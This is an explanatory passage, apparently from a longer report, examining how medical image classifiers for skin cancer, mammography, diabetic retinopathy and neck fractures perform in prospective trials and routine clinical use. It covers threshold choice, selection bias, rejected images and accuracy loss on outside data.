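| | Cancers found | Visits to a doctor |
|---|---|---|
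| With the app | 16 | 308 |
| Without it, where 25% would see a doctor | 5 | 250 |
| Without it, where 90% would see a doctor | 18 | 900 |

Where care is scarce, the app more than triples the number of cancers found and adds 58 visits. Where care is easy to get, it avoids many visits but leaves two more cancers undetected. Of the numbers in this calculation, an audit can provide only the sensitivity and specificity, because nobody in an audit has to choose a lesion, photograph it at home or decide what to do about the result.

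*An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to identify skin conditions from photographs. Those with an AI tool were right 22.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those who searched the web. The tool also made them more confident, but it did not improve their understanding of what to do next.

A Dutch trial of nearly 20,000 people gave some members of a health insurance plan free access to an app and compared them with a control group. After a year, those with the app were no more likely to have had a skin cancer diagnosis, but they had made more visits for benign lesions, according to MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps*. One plausible reason for the extra visits is that people with an app photograph spots they would otherwise have ignored.

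According to The Hospitalist, Marlies Wakkee, who led the trial, suggested that people in the control group may have been unusually motivated to see a doctor about suspicious growths. If so, the trial resembles the last row of the table more than the middle one, and an app might still find more cancers where few people can see a dermatologist. Patients there would also need someone to examine and treat the lesions it flags.

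## Prospective studies and trials with patients

In a prospective study, researchers take patients and pictures as they come, whereas in an app audit or a test on stored images, somebody has already chosen the lesions and taken usable photographs. The researchers in a prospective study can also fix the threshold before they know any diagnoses, so they cannot pick the one that gives the best results. In some studies, they show doctors the score and record whether the doctors change their minds.

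A study can enroll patients as they arrive and still have an unusual mix of lesions. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, reviewed 11 prospective studies that used dermoscopy. Nine accepted only certain lesions, such as pigmented ones or those a doctor suspected were melanoma. As in Han's 2020 study of biopsied cases, the missing lesions include melanomas that nobody suspected, which probably makes sensitivity look too high, and obviously harmless lesions, which probably makes specificity look too low.

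On average, the programs performed about as well as the dermatologists, with a pooled sensitivity of 80.9% and specificity of 75.6%, compared with 78.6% and 75.3% for the dermatologists. But the programs' sensitivities ranged from 16.4% to 100%, so the average is a poor predictor of how any one program will perform.

### A competition winner in the clinic

The 16.4% figure very probably refers to the program that won the 2018 ISIC competition. *Comparison of humans versus mobile phone-powered artificial intelligence* (Menzies, Sinz and colleagues, 2023) tested it alongside a newer program at two specialist centres in Australia and Austria. The software company MetaOptima supplied both programs and sponsored the trial, according to the registry entry, *The assessment of experimental artificial intelligence (AI) algorithms* (ANZCTR). Researchers used phones with a simple optical attachment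 to photograph 172 pigmented lesions that doctors had already decided to biopsy or remove. The programs and the clinicians each chose one of seven diagnoses. *Diagnosis of suspicious pigmented lesions in specialist settings with artificial intelligence* (Matin and Dinnes, 2023) gives the counts.

| | Correct diagnoses (of 172) |
|---|---|
| Newer program | 127 (74%) |
| Specialists | 125 (73%) |
| 2018 competition winner | 105 (61%) |
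| Novices (junior doctors and trainees) | 90 (52%) |

The newer program matched the specialists overall, but it made different mistakes. It recognised 64 of the 73 moles, compared with the specialists' 54, and 28 of the 55 melanomas, compared with their 34. The difference on melanomas could be due to chance. Still, if these diagnoses decided who had a biopsy, recognising ten more moles would not make up for missing six more melanomas.

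The competition winner had done far better in an earlier online experiment. According to the registry entry, the best program there beat experts by an average of seven lesions in every 30. In the clinic, the winner trailed the specialists by about three and a half in every 30. Menzies and colleagues also describe it as significantly better than the novices, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference (−0.5 to 18.0 percentage points) just includes zero.

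One reason for the reversal is that the specialists examined the patients in the clinic, whereas in the online experiment they saw only images. The winning program also had to classify phone pictures of lesions that were all suspicious enough to remove. But the newer program performed better on the same lesions, so the winner's training or design must have contributed. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues cite this trial as evidence that programs trained on larger and more varied image collections do better in practice. That is plausible, although the two programs also differed in design.

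At a sensitivity of 16.4%, the winner would have correctly classified 9 of the 55 melanomas. One of the two programs also had a specificity for melanoma of 98.3%, which is consistent with it hardly ever giving that diagnosis. As with Han's network, few correct first diagnoses do not prove that the program ranked the lesions badly. A clinic that applied a suitable threshold to the program's melanoma score might have caught many more melanomas.

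The second part of the trial was closer to ordinary skin checks. Clinicians and programs assessed 5,696 lesions on 66 high-risk patients and decided whether to dismiss, monitor or biopsy each one. Only 18 lesions were malignant. When monitoring counted as dismissal, the best version of the newer program made the correct decision 0.5 percentage points less often than the specialists, which is about 28 more wrong decisions among the 66 patients. Small differences in accuracy matter here because a program that dismissed every lesion would have been right 99.7% of the time. Harald Kittler, one of the researchers, said in MedUni Vienna's *Skin cancer diagnoses using AI are as reliable as those made by medical experts* that the program would remove more benign lesions than experts would.

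Neither the doctors nor the patients saw the programs' answers, so the trial does not show whether those answers would have improved care. It also included only patients with skin types I to III.

### A threshold fixed in advance

In *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)*, Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023) tested ADAE, the program that won the 2020 ISIC competition, at Memorial Sloan Kettering. Before enrolling anyone, they found the threshold at which ADAE had detected 95% of the melanomas in the competition's test images. They kept that threshold and predicted that ADAE would detect at least 90% of melanomas in the clinic.

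The study enrolled 435 patients who had agreed to a biopsy to rule out melanoma. They had 603 lesions, including 95 melanomas. ADAE flagged 92 of the melanomas, a sensitivity of 96.8% (95% CI 91.1% to 98.9%). Its specificity was 37.4%. The prediction was correct, which is good evidence that a threshold chosen on stored images can work on new patients.

ADAE was no worse at classifying biopsied lesions in the clinic than in the competition. Its AUC was 0.857 in the clinic and 0.854 on the competition images with a biopsy result. The higher competition AUC of 0.949 came from a test set that also included lesions that nobody had needed to biopsy, which are usually easier to classify.

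Busy doctors might have left certain patients out of the study, which could still have biased the result. The researchers therefore ran ADAE on 408 eligible lesions that the same clinics had biopsied without enrolling the patient. It flagged all 25 melanomas among them and had a specificity of 34.7%.

ADAE's specificity depended heavily on who had chosen the lesions. One dermatologist enrolled 389 lesions, of which 23 were melanomas, and ADAE cleared 45% of the other 366. Another enrolled 56, of which 29 were melanomas, and ADAE cleared none of the other 27. The second dermatologist evidently biopsied only very suspicious lesions, so none were easy for ADAE to clear. Specificity was also lower for patients aged 65 or over (24%) than for younger patients (46%).

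The dermatologists saw the score and said what they would do if they could change their plan. Every lesion was biopsied anyway, so their decisions could be checked against the results.

| Rule | Melanomas left without a biopsy (of 95) | Other lesions spared a biopsy (of 508) |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy everything | 0 | 0 |
| Biopsy what ADAE flags | 3 | 190 |
| Dermatologists' choice after seeing the score | 4 | 171 |

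The dermatologists did about as well as the threshold alone. They would have biopsied two of the three melanomas that ADAE cleared, but not three that it flagged. All four melanomas they would not have biopsied were invasive, though for two of them they chose monitoring or another test, which might have led to a later biopsy. About 43 lesions would have avoided a biopsy for each melanoma not biopsied. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse it is to delay a melanoma diagnosis than to remove a harmless mole.

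Seeing the score helped the dermatologists rank the lesions more accurately, raising their AUC from 0.780 to 0.816. But it worsened their calibration, raising their average estimate of the chance of melanoma from 20% to 24% when the true share was 16%.

These were hypothetical decisions by 11 dermatologists at one cancer centre, and one of the dermatologists contributed almost two-thirds of the lesions. The patients were 96% White, and none of the lesions came from a patient with skin type V or VI. A later study covered eight German university hospitals and four camera set-ups. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the program in that study was more sensitive than the dermatologists but less specific. The researchers collected the images prospectively but analysed them with ADAE only afterwards.

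### How selection and exclusions change the figures

Skin Analytics, a London company, makes DERM+ and the DERM software that some NHS clinics use. HealthDay (2026) reports results for DERM+ that the company's Helen Marsden and her colleagues presented at a dermatology meeting in March. They used a phone with a dermoscopic lens to photograph 1,074 lesions that doctors had already selected for biopsy. The software's quality check rejected 82 images. Among the remaining 992, DERM+ had a sensitivity of 93.7% for melanoma, 100% for squamous cell carcinoma and 99.2% for basal cell carcinoma. Its specificity was 24.4%.

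DERM+ flagged 118 of 126 melanomas and cleared 117 of 479 non-malignant lesions. If doctors had cancelled the biopsy of every lesion it cleared, they would have avoided about 15 unnecessary biopsies for each missed melanoma. The same calculation for ADAE gives about 63. The comparison is rough because the patients differed and ADAE screened only for melanoma.

The effect of the 82 rejected images depends on what a clinic does with them. If melanomas were as common among them as among the rest, about ten of them showed melanomas. Counting those as missed would lower sensitivity to 87%. If the clinic instead biopsied every lesion with a rejected image, sensitivity would stay at 94%, but specificity would fall to about 23%. Leaving out the rejected images makes the software look slightly better than it would be in either case.

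Including only lesions already selected for biopsy could have a much larger effect. Suppose the same doctors had also examined and dismissed 2,000 other lesions, ten of which were melanomas. If DERM+ cleared 80% of the harmless ones and caught five of the melanomas, its specificity over all the lesions would be 69% and its sensitivity 90%. The published specificity of 24.4% therefore poorly predicts how many false alarms the software would raise in general practice. The published sensitivity of 93.7% could be too optimistic there, because it comes only from melanomas that a doctor had noticed.

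*Assessment of Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Detect Melanoma* (2019), an earlier trial of the company's software, reported a much better specificity of 64.8% at 100% sensitivity. That figure comes from a point on the ROC curve that researchers can find only once they know which lesions were melanomas, but a clinic has to set its threshold before knowing this.

The same problem affects a study of DEXI, a program that was trained on more than 66,000 dermoscopic images and scores lesions from 0 to 10. The study, published in *Mayo Clinic Proceedings* in October 2026, covered 261 lesions from 178 patients who had total body photography and then a biopsy (HealthDay, 2026). With a cutoff of 3.0, the sensitivity was 93.7% and the specificity 75%.

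Jenny Link of the Mayo Clinic said that the team had "identified 3.0 as a potential DEXI score threshold". The researchers therefore appear to have chosen the cutoff using the same lesions on which they measured its accuracy. A cutoff chosen this way is fitted partly to chance features of one sample. If a few cancers happen to score 3.1, a cutoff of 3.0 catches them, but similar cancers in the next group of patients may score 2.9 and be missed. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists an earlier Swiss study that used a cutoff of 5.0 for the same program, so 3.0 was not an established choice.

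The published counts of 14 melanomas, 65 other skin cancers and 160 benign lesions add up to 239. The percentages fit those counts exactly (74 of 79 cancers and 120 of 160 benign lesions), so the other 22 lesions were probably left out of the calculation. If they were borderline cases, leaving them out made the task easier. The sample also has too few melanomas for a precise estimate of sensitivity. Even if DEXI detected all 14, its true sensitivity for melanoma could be below 80%. Link herself said that the tool needs further validation.

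### What doctors do with the advice

Most developers intend their programs to advise a doctor, so the accuracy of the doctor and program together matters more than the accuracy of the program alone. Krakowski and colleagues combined ten studies in which clinicians diagnosed skin cancer with and without a program's help. With help, average sensitivity rose from 74.8% to 81.1% and specificity from 81.5% to 86.1%, and the least experienced clinicians improved the most.

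| | Sensitivity without and with help | Specificity without and with help |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 81.8%, 86.5% | 79.2%, 87.2% |
| Dermatology trainees and interns | 77.8%, 85.4% | 80.1%, 87.6% |
| Others, such as GPs, nurses and students | 66.3%, 79.3% | 70.1%, 80.9% |

*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports a similar pattern for PanDerm, the newer foundation model. In an experiment with 41 readers, accuracy rose by 17% for the least experienced group and 6% for the most experienced.

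These gains probably overstate the benefit in practice. Only three of the ten studies took place in clinics. In most of the ten, each clinician also judged each case twice, first without the program and then with it, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

Kim, Na and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions*, followed trainee doctors at two Korean hospitals. For 144 patients, the trainees made a diagnosis, consulted a version of Han's program and could then revise their answer. Their accuracy rose from 46.5% to 58.3%. For a control group of 141 other patients, the trainees looked at the photographs again without the program, and their accuracy rose from 46.1% to 51.8%. The difference in final accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant. The groups were also unbalanced, because the least experienced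 doctors saw more of the patients in the AI group.

The trainees who consulted the program changed their first diagnosis in 41 cases, and the new diagnosis was right in 29 and wrong in 12. Correct diagnoses rose by 17, from 67 to 84, so the program's advice, or the second look, must have turned 12 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. The trainees recognised 18 of the 23 cancers before consulting the program and 17 after. That drop could easily be chance, but the program's own first choice had identified only 12 of the 23 as cancer.

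Philipp Tschandl and colleagues studied the effect of wrong advice in a 2020 experiment with 302 readers from 41 countries. The readers classified dermoscopic images in batches of 28, first alone and then with a program's help. With good support, readers did better than either they or the program did alone, but faulty advice misled readers at every level, including experts. Krakowski and colleagues note that a randomised trial by Han's group also found that clinicians did worse when the program was wrong. A doctor's supervision is therefore only a partial safeguard. If a new camera makes a program less accurate, some doctors will accept its wrong answers and make mistakes that they would not have made alone.

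There is little evidence from dermatologists in clinics. A review by Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues found only one prospective study that reported sensitivity and specificity for dermatologists working with an AI program. In that study, by Winkler's group, 22 dermatologists examined 228 lesions, including 38 melanomas. Sensitivity was 84.2% without the program and 100% with it, a difference of six melanomas, and specificity rose from 72.1% to 83.7%. The review gives the sensitivity with the program as 91.9%, but its accuracy figure for the same dermatologists is consistent only with 100%.

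### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The strongest evidence that an image classifier can improve care comes from mammography. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the MASAI trial, which compared screening with and without an AI program in more than 100,000 Swedish women. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, the program gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

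The trial included 53,043 women in the group screened with the program and 52,872 in the group screened without it (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). Earlier results from the trial showed 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers found (ICT&health, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, 2026).

Some cancers found by screening might never have caused harm, so finding more of them is not enough to show a benefit. The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which appear after a normal screening and before the next one, or within two years. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the program and 73.8% without it, and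 specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading*.

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with the program and 93 without. A difference of 11 could easily be due to chance, and the data are compatible with a range from roughly a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes Gommers as saying that the trial "was not powered to show superiority". It was designed to show that the program did not make screening meaningfully worse, and it did show this. The program also greatly reduced the radiologists' work.

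The rise in sensitivity has stronger statistical support (*p* = 0.031) but is easier to misread. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval together, that screening found. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with the program and 262 without, a difference of 76, while only 11 fewer cancers appeared later. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Many were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, according to Nordic Life Science's *AI*. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to some women being treated for cancers that would never have harmed them. Two years of follow-up is too short to show which is more common.

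MASAI avoided several weaknesses of the skin studies. It enrolled women attending ordinary screening rather than selecting suspicious cases. Random allocation made the two groups alike in age, risk and equipment, apart from chance differences. Follow-up also revealed cancers in women whose mammograms had looked normal, which a study limited to biopsied lesions cannot do. Because the trial compared two complete ways of working, its results included the effect of radiologists accepting or ignoring the program's marks. A shortcut could not have produced the 76 additional cancers found, though it could still have affected the program's scores.

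The result applies most directly to screening programmes like Sweden's. Much of the reduction in workload came from dropping the second reading, so a country where one radiologist already reads each mammogram has less to gain. The rate of interval cancers also depends on the time between screenings, which in Sweden is usually 18 months to two years. A different classifier, or a retrained version of the same one, could perform differently, and mammogram classifiers can lose accuracy on images from scanners not represented in their training data.

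Applying the result to skin cancer would be a much bigger step. Mammography uses standardised images of one organ to look for one disease, whereas a skin program may receive phone pictures of hundreds of conditions. In the randomised trial by Han's group, the doctors could not use dermoscopy, and the trial's 576 patients were far too few to compare how many cancers doctors miss with and without a program.

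## Observation of classifiers in routine use

The Swedish breast-screening trial had a fixed plan for who would read each mammogram, but ordinary clinics work under conditions that no plan controls, such as a dim room, a slow internet connection or a software update on the imaging machine. These conditions can make a program useless to a patient even if its network never misreads an image. Researchers have studied them by watching clinics at work and by running commercial programs on years of images from routine care.

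### Google's eye-screening system in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retina specialists, and its health ministry aims to screen 60% of those people every year. Google worked with the ministry to equip 11 clinics with a classifier for detecting the disease in photographs of the retina. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed the nurses who used it. The fieldwork took eight months (NZ Optics, *Adding a human perspective to AI*) and covered clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces (Google, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

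Without the system, a nurse took the photographs and emailed them to an ophthalmologist, often in batches covering several weeks. The answer usually came one or two weeks later. Nurses sent some suspicious pictures by instant message, but a reply still normally took days. Most nurses felt able to tell an abnormal retina from a normal one but could not say how severe the disease was. An immediate result was therefore an improvement. Doctors also tended to dismiss the nurses' own readings ("They don't believe us," one nurse told Beede and colleagues), and some nurses hoped that the program would back them up.

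The main problem was that the system often gave no result. Its developers had trained it on high-quality pictures and set it to reject images below a certain standard. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to an April 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*. Patients whose pictures it rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid time off. Nurses sometimes believed that the eye in a rejected picture was healthy and the trip unnecessary. They also lost time retaking or editing pictures to try to get the system to accept them.

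The system analysed images on remote computers, so the clinic had to upload every photograph over its internet connection. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic saw only ten people in its first two hours.

None of these failures is a wrong diagnosis, and a test that excludes rejected images would miss them all. The rejection rule is defensible, because a guess based on a blurred picture could leave a patient with untreated disease. But a stricter rule sends more healthy people on long journeys to a specialist, so how strict it should be depends on how far away the specialist is.

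Several of the researchers worked for Google, so they had little reason to exaggerate the system's faults. Observation and interviews are good ways to discover such problems, but they can't show how many patients went without treatment as a result.

### The accuracy of the Thai system

Paisan Ruamviboonsuk, one of Beede's co-authors, led a prospective study of the system's accuracy, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022). The study included 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its reading and referral advice immediately, and regional retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard. A separate panel of specialists provided the reference diagnosis.

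For sight-threatening retinopathy, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the regional specialists. It therefore did at least as well, in patients who came for routine screening, as the specialists whose workload it was meant to reduce.

This result is consistent with the nurses' complaints. The clinics referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) for reasons that included retinopathy, unreadable images and poor eyesight. If the accuracy figures all describe the same patients, about 18% had sight-threatening disease, and the system would have flagged about 20%. Many of the other referrals were presumably for unreadable images or poor eyesight.

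The quality of the photographs can greatly affect how many healthy people are referred. Suppose a clinic uses a network as accurate as this one to screen 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. The system rejects the pictures of one person in five, and the clinic refers all of those people. It will then refer 213 healthy people, 180 because of a rejected picture and 33 because the network made a mistake. Better lighting or a better camera could therefore prevent far more of these referrals than a perfect network, which would prevent only the 33.

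*Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), a comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, lists slow connections, camera and operator problems, and the lack of universal electronic records as obstacles that have no validated solutions.

### Seven programs on the same veterans

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) compared seven eye-screening programs from five companies. All seven had regulatory approval or were in clinical use somewhere, and one had FDA approval. The researchers ran them on 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans, taken for routine screening at Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals in Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018. The programs did not affect anyone's care, but the researchers kept every image regardless of quality, which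 few tests on stored images do.

Compared with the VA's original readings, the programs' sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and their specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%.

The sensitivity figures count both retinopathy and unreadable photographs as positive, because the VA wanted to refer patients with either. Retinopathy appeared in 13.2% of the screening visits, and another 11.1% produced unreadable photographs. A program that detected every case of retinopathy but treated all the unreadable photographs as healthy would have had a sensitivity of only 54%. The lowest sensitivity therefore does not mean that a program missed half of the diseased eyes, and some of the differences between products may reflect how they handled unreadable photographs.

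Unreadable photographs also complicate the comparison between the two cities. The programs' positive predictive values were lower in Atlanta (25% to 39%) than in Seattle (42% to 63%). Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to retinopathy being less common in Atlanta (14.8%) than in Seattle (30.0%), but their table of patients shows that those percentages include unreadable photographs. Without them, the figures are 12.3% and 13.7%, so most of the gap came from unreadable photographs. These came from 2.5% of visits in Atlanta, where staff routinely used drops to widen the pupils, had extensive training and retook poor photographs, and from 16.2% of visits in Seattle, where staff did not routinely use the drops.

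The researchers also had experts regrade the photographs from 735 visits without seeing the original readings. Measured against the experts, the VA's graders had a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 84.4%. Only program G was not significantly worse than the graders on either measure. Programs E and F were more sensitive than the graders, at 92.7%, but raised more false alarms. Program A was more specific than the graders, at 90.0%. Different thresholds could explain part of these differences.

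Program A had a sensitivity of 74.4% for proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, in which fragile new blood vessels grow and can cause severe loss of sight. That corresponds to missing 11 of 43 cases, which a cautious threshold can't explain. The VA graders missed none of the 43.

Lee and colleagues suggest that their results were worse than those of earlier studies because a program can lose accuracy on patients unlike those in its training data, and because many earlier studies had removed poor images or patients with other eye diseases. The study did not establish why the products differed so much. The companies had used different training data, and some programs may have analysed more of the pictures from each visit. Developers may also have designed their programs for different referral cut-offs. The VA refers patients with even mild retinopathy, whereas many health systems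 wait until it is moderate. Mild cases made up 72% of the recorded disease, so a program designed for the later cut-off would score low on sensitivity at the VA. Most of the companies do not publish how they trained their programs, so outsiders can't tell how much each of these differences mattered.

The University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* names the five companies as Eyenuk, Retina-AI Health, Airdoc, Retmarker and OphtAI. The researchers had promised not to reveal which company made which program, so a hospital that uses one of these products can't tell whether it has program A. They had invited 23 companies, and 18 did not take part. If companies with weaker products were more likely to decline, the range of performance across the whole market could be even wider.

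### A software upgrade on mammography machines

Seattle and Atlanta differed in their long-standing habits. A clinic's images can also change from one day to the next. Researchers in Aberdeen found this when they tested Mia, a breast-screening program made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 screenings from north-east Scotland between 2016 and 2019. Two people had read each set of mammograms at the time, and the service had recalled 5.0% of the women for further tests.

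Mia gives each woman a score between 0 and 1. At its maker's preset threshold of 0.1117, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women. Its AUC was 0.95, so it ranked the women well, but the threshold was wrong for these machines. Nobody had previously evaluated Mia on this model of machine.

The researchers gave the company 16,204 of the screenings to set a new threshold, and it chose 0.2938. At that threshold, Mia's monthly recall rate jumped on each of four machines, at different times. Mia had not changed, but information stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrades and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards.

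Because the machines were upgraded on different dates, this is strong evidence that the upgrade was responsible. A change in the women attending is unlikely to have coincided with the upgrade at each machine. The upgrade included several image enhancements, and the researchers did not establish which of them affected Mia. The upgrade did not noticeably affect the first human reader, whose monthly recall rate stayed between 2.5% and 7.9% throughout.

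A fixed threshold fails after such a change because a given score no longer means the same thing. In an invented example, a program screens 10,000 healthy women and 80 women with cancer at a threshold of 0.30. Two thousand of the healthy women score between 0.20 and 0.30. If an upgrade adds 0.10 to every score, all 2,000 cross the threshold.

| | Healthy women recalled (of 10,000) | Cancers flagged (of 80) |
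|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade, threshold 0.30 | 1,000 | 70 |
| Every score rises by 0.10, threshold still 0.30 | 3,000 | 76 |
| Every score rises by 0.10, threshold moved to 0.40 | 1,000 | 70 |
| Every score falls by 0.10, threshold still 0.30 | 500 | 55 |

The AUC is the same in all four rows. A clinic would notice the rise within weeks because its recalls would triple. A fall is more dangerous because the clinic would miss 15 more cancers, which could take months or years to appear, and the drop in recalls might look like an improvement.

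In Scotland, the company set separate thresholds of 0.2712 for the old software and 0.4319 for the new. On 45,444 screenings that it had not used to choose them, Mia's recall rate fell from 48.3% to 13.0%. Mia flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found, while the first human reader flagged 261. It also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers. But the first reader recalled only 5.4% of the women, and the UK standard for two readers is under 9%. The new thresholds corrected the jump but did not make Mia suitable to decide recalls alone, and its maker recommends using it alongside human readers.

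Setting a new threshold also takes time, because cancers are rare in screening. Each of the four main machines screened roughly 4,500 women a year, and screening found cancer in about 36 of them. The first sample in this study contained too few cancers from after the upgrade, and the company needed 35 more.

Other programs have had the same problem as Mia. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a test of Google's mammography program on new cases at 12 NHS sites, which did not affect the women's care. On 115,973 stored mammograms, the program had shown a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first reader, counting cancers that appeared during 39 months of follow-up. But its scores on the new cases had shifted enough to require a new threshold. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*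 (2026), Blum, Morant and colleagues tried separate thresholds for three types of machine in Switzerland. They had 130 cancers, or about 43 per type, so a threshold for any one type would be imprecise.

AI programs for breast screening have also done well in routine use. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports on 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites, where 119 radiologists chose whether to use an AI program. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women when they used it (37.4 per 1,000, compared with 38.3). Because of that choice, the two groups of women may have differed in ways that affected the result. But the randomised Swedish trial also found more cancers with a program, which makes a real benefit more likely.

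### Fractures of the neck

In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Failure Mode Analysis of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Voter, Larson and colleagues (2021) ran a commercial program made by Aidoc on 1,904 emergency CT scans of the neck. The program, which is meant to help hospitals manage growing numbers of scans, found 67 of 122 fractures, a sensitivity of 54.9% (95% CI 45.7% to 63.9%), and raised 106 false alarms.

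The program agreed with the neuroradiologist on 91.5% of the scans, but a program that never flagged anything would have been right on 93.6% of them.

Ridley (2021), in *Does radiology AI need more clinical validation?*, quotes the researchers as saying that the missed fractures included a disproportionate number of old fractures, fractures of the vertebral body (the solid front part of each bone) and fractures of osteophytes (bony spurs that grow with age). Most of the false alarms came from wear in the spine, which can leave irregular edges or loose pieces of bone that resemble a break. The scanner model made no significant difference, so this does not look like the problem in Scotland. A hospital with many elderly patients would see more of both kinds of error.

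The same product did better elsewhere. Small, Osler and colleagues (2021) tested it on 665 scans in *CT Cervical Spine Fracture Detection Using a Convolutional Neural Network*, and *SpineMAE*, a later comparison of published results, gives the product's sensitivity in that study as 76%. A conference abstract from the American Roentgen Ray Society (ARRS, 2024) reports that the product found 90 of 108 fractures (83.3%), with 28 false alarms.

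The abstract covered only acute fractures, while Voter and colleagues also counted old ones, which probably explains part of the gap. An old fracture is usually less urgent than a fresh one, so the 54.9% figure may overstate how dangerous the program was. Even so, the figure gives little reason to relax when the program flags nothing.

Even 54.9% could be too high, because Voter and colleagues had experts re-examine only the scans on which the program and the neuroradiologist disagreed. If both missed a fracture, the scan counted as correctly cleared.

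### Patients whom the program cleared

Studies of routine care are least able to detect missed disease, because a clinic normally stops checking for disease once it has cleared a patient. The Thai study avoided this problem by having specialists check every image. Breast-screening services can count interval cancers, although delays during the COVID-19 pandemic left Scotland's records incomplete. Skin clinics have no regular repeat screening to bring cleared patients back.

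Some NHS services use DERM, a Skin Analytics program, to sort patients whom GPs have urgently referred with suspected skin cancer. When DERM flags a lesion, a dermatologist can examine it and order a biopsy, so the clinic can find out whether the flag was right. If the clinic discharges a patient because DERM cleared the lesion, it will learn of a missed melanoma only if the patient comes back and somebody connects the new diagnosis with the old image. Routine records can therefore give a good estimate of DERM's positive predictive value but a poor one of its sensitivity. The DERM+ study can't provide the missing sensitivity estimate, because it covered only lesions that doctors had chosen to biopsy.

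The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and tests, published an early value assessment of DERM in 2025. Such an assessment can allow the NHS to use a promising product on condition that more evidence is collected in the meantime. This is reasonable if the new evidence includes what happened to the patients whom DERM cleared. Otherwise, several more years of use would add many cases without showing how many cancers it misses.

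Having dermatologists recheck a sample of the cleared lesions is a weak check on how many melanomas a program misses. Suppose a program flags 190 melanomas in a year and clears 10,000 lesions, ten of which are also melanomas, so its sensitivity is 95%. If a dermatologist rechecks 500 of the cleared lesions at random, the chance of finding none of the ten is about 60%. A sample of that size with no melanomas is also compatible with as many as 60 missed melanomas, or a sensitivity of only 76%.

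Cancer registries could cover all 10,000 lesions, because they record later diagnoses wherever the patient is treated. But a melanoma may take years to be diagnosed, and staff would still have to work out whether it was the mole that the program had cleared.

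## Surveys of published studies and official records

The cases of the Stanford rulers, the chest drains and the Scottish software upgrade show how classifiers can fail, but not how often they do. Researchers may have published them partly because the failures were striking. A systematic review gives a fairer picture because reviewers include every study they find that meets criteria set in advance. For products already on sale, regulators keep records of recalls and reported problems.

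### How much accuracy falls on outside images

For *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (2022), Yu, Mohajer and Eng searched for studies from January 2015 to April 2021 that had tested a radiology program on external images. They found 83 studies of 86 programs and compared each program's internal and external results. The table converts the percentages in AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* into counts.

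| Change in AUC from the internal to the external test | Programs (of 86) |
|---|---|
| Rise of 0.10 or more | 1 |
| Rise of 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 |
| Change of less than 0.05 | 40 |
| Fall of 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 |
| Fall of 0.10 or more | 21 |

Including small declines, 70 of the 86 programs (81%) did worse on external images. Even a 0.05 drop in AUC can matter. If a program's AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the chance that it ranks a healthy patient above a sick one doubles from 5% to 10%.

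The external test sets were much smaller than the development sets, so chance affected their results more. But chance alone should raise about as many results as it lowers, which would mean about 43 falls rather than 70. Large falls also outnumbered large rises by 42 to 4, though this is partly because an AUC that is already high, such as 0.97, cannot rise by 0.05.

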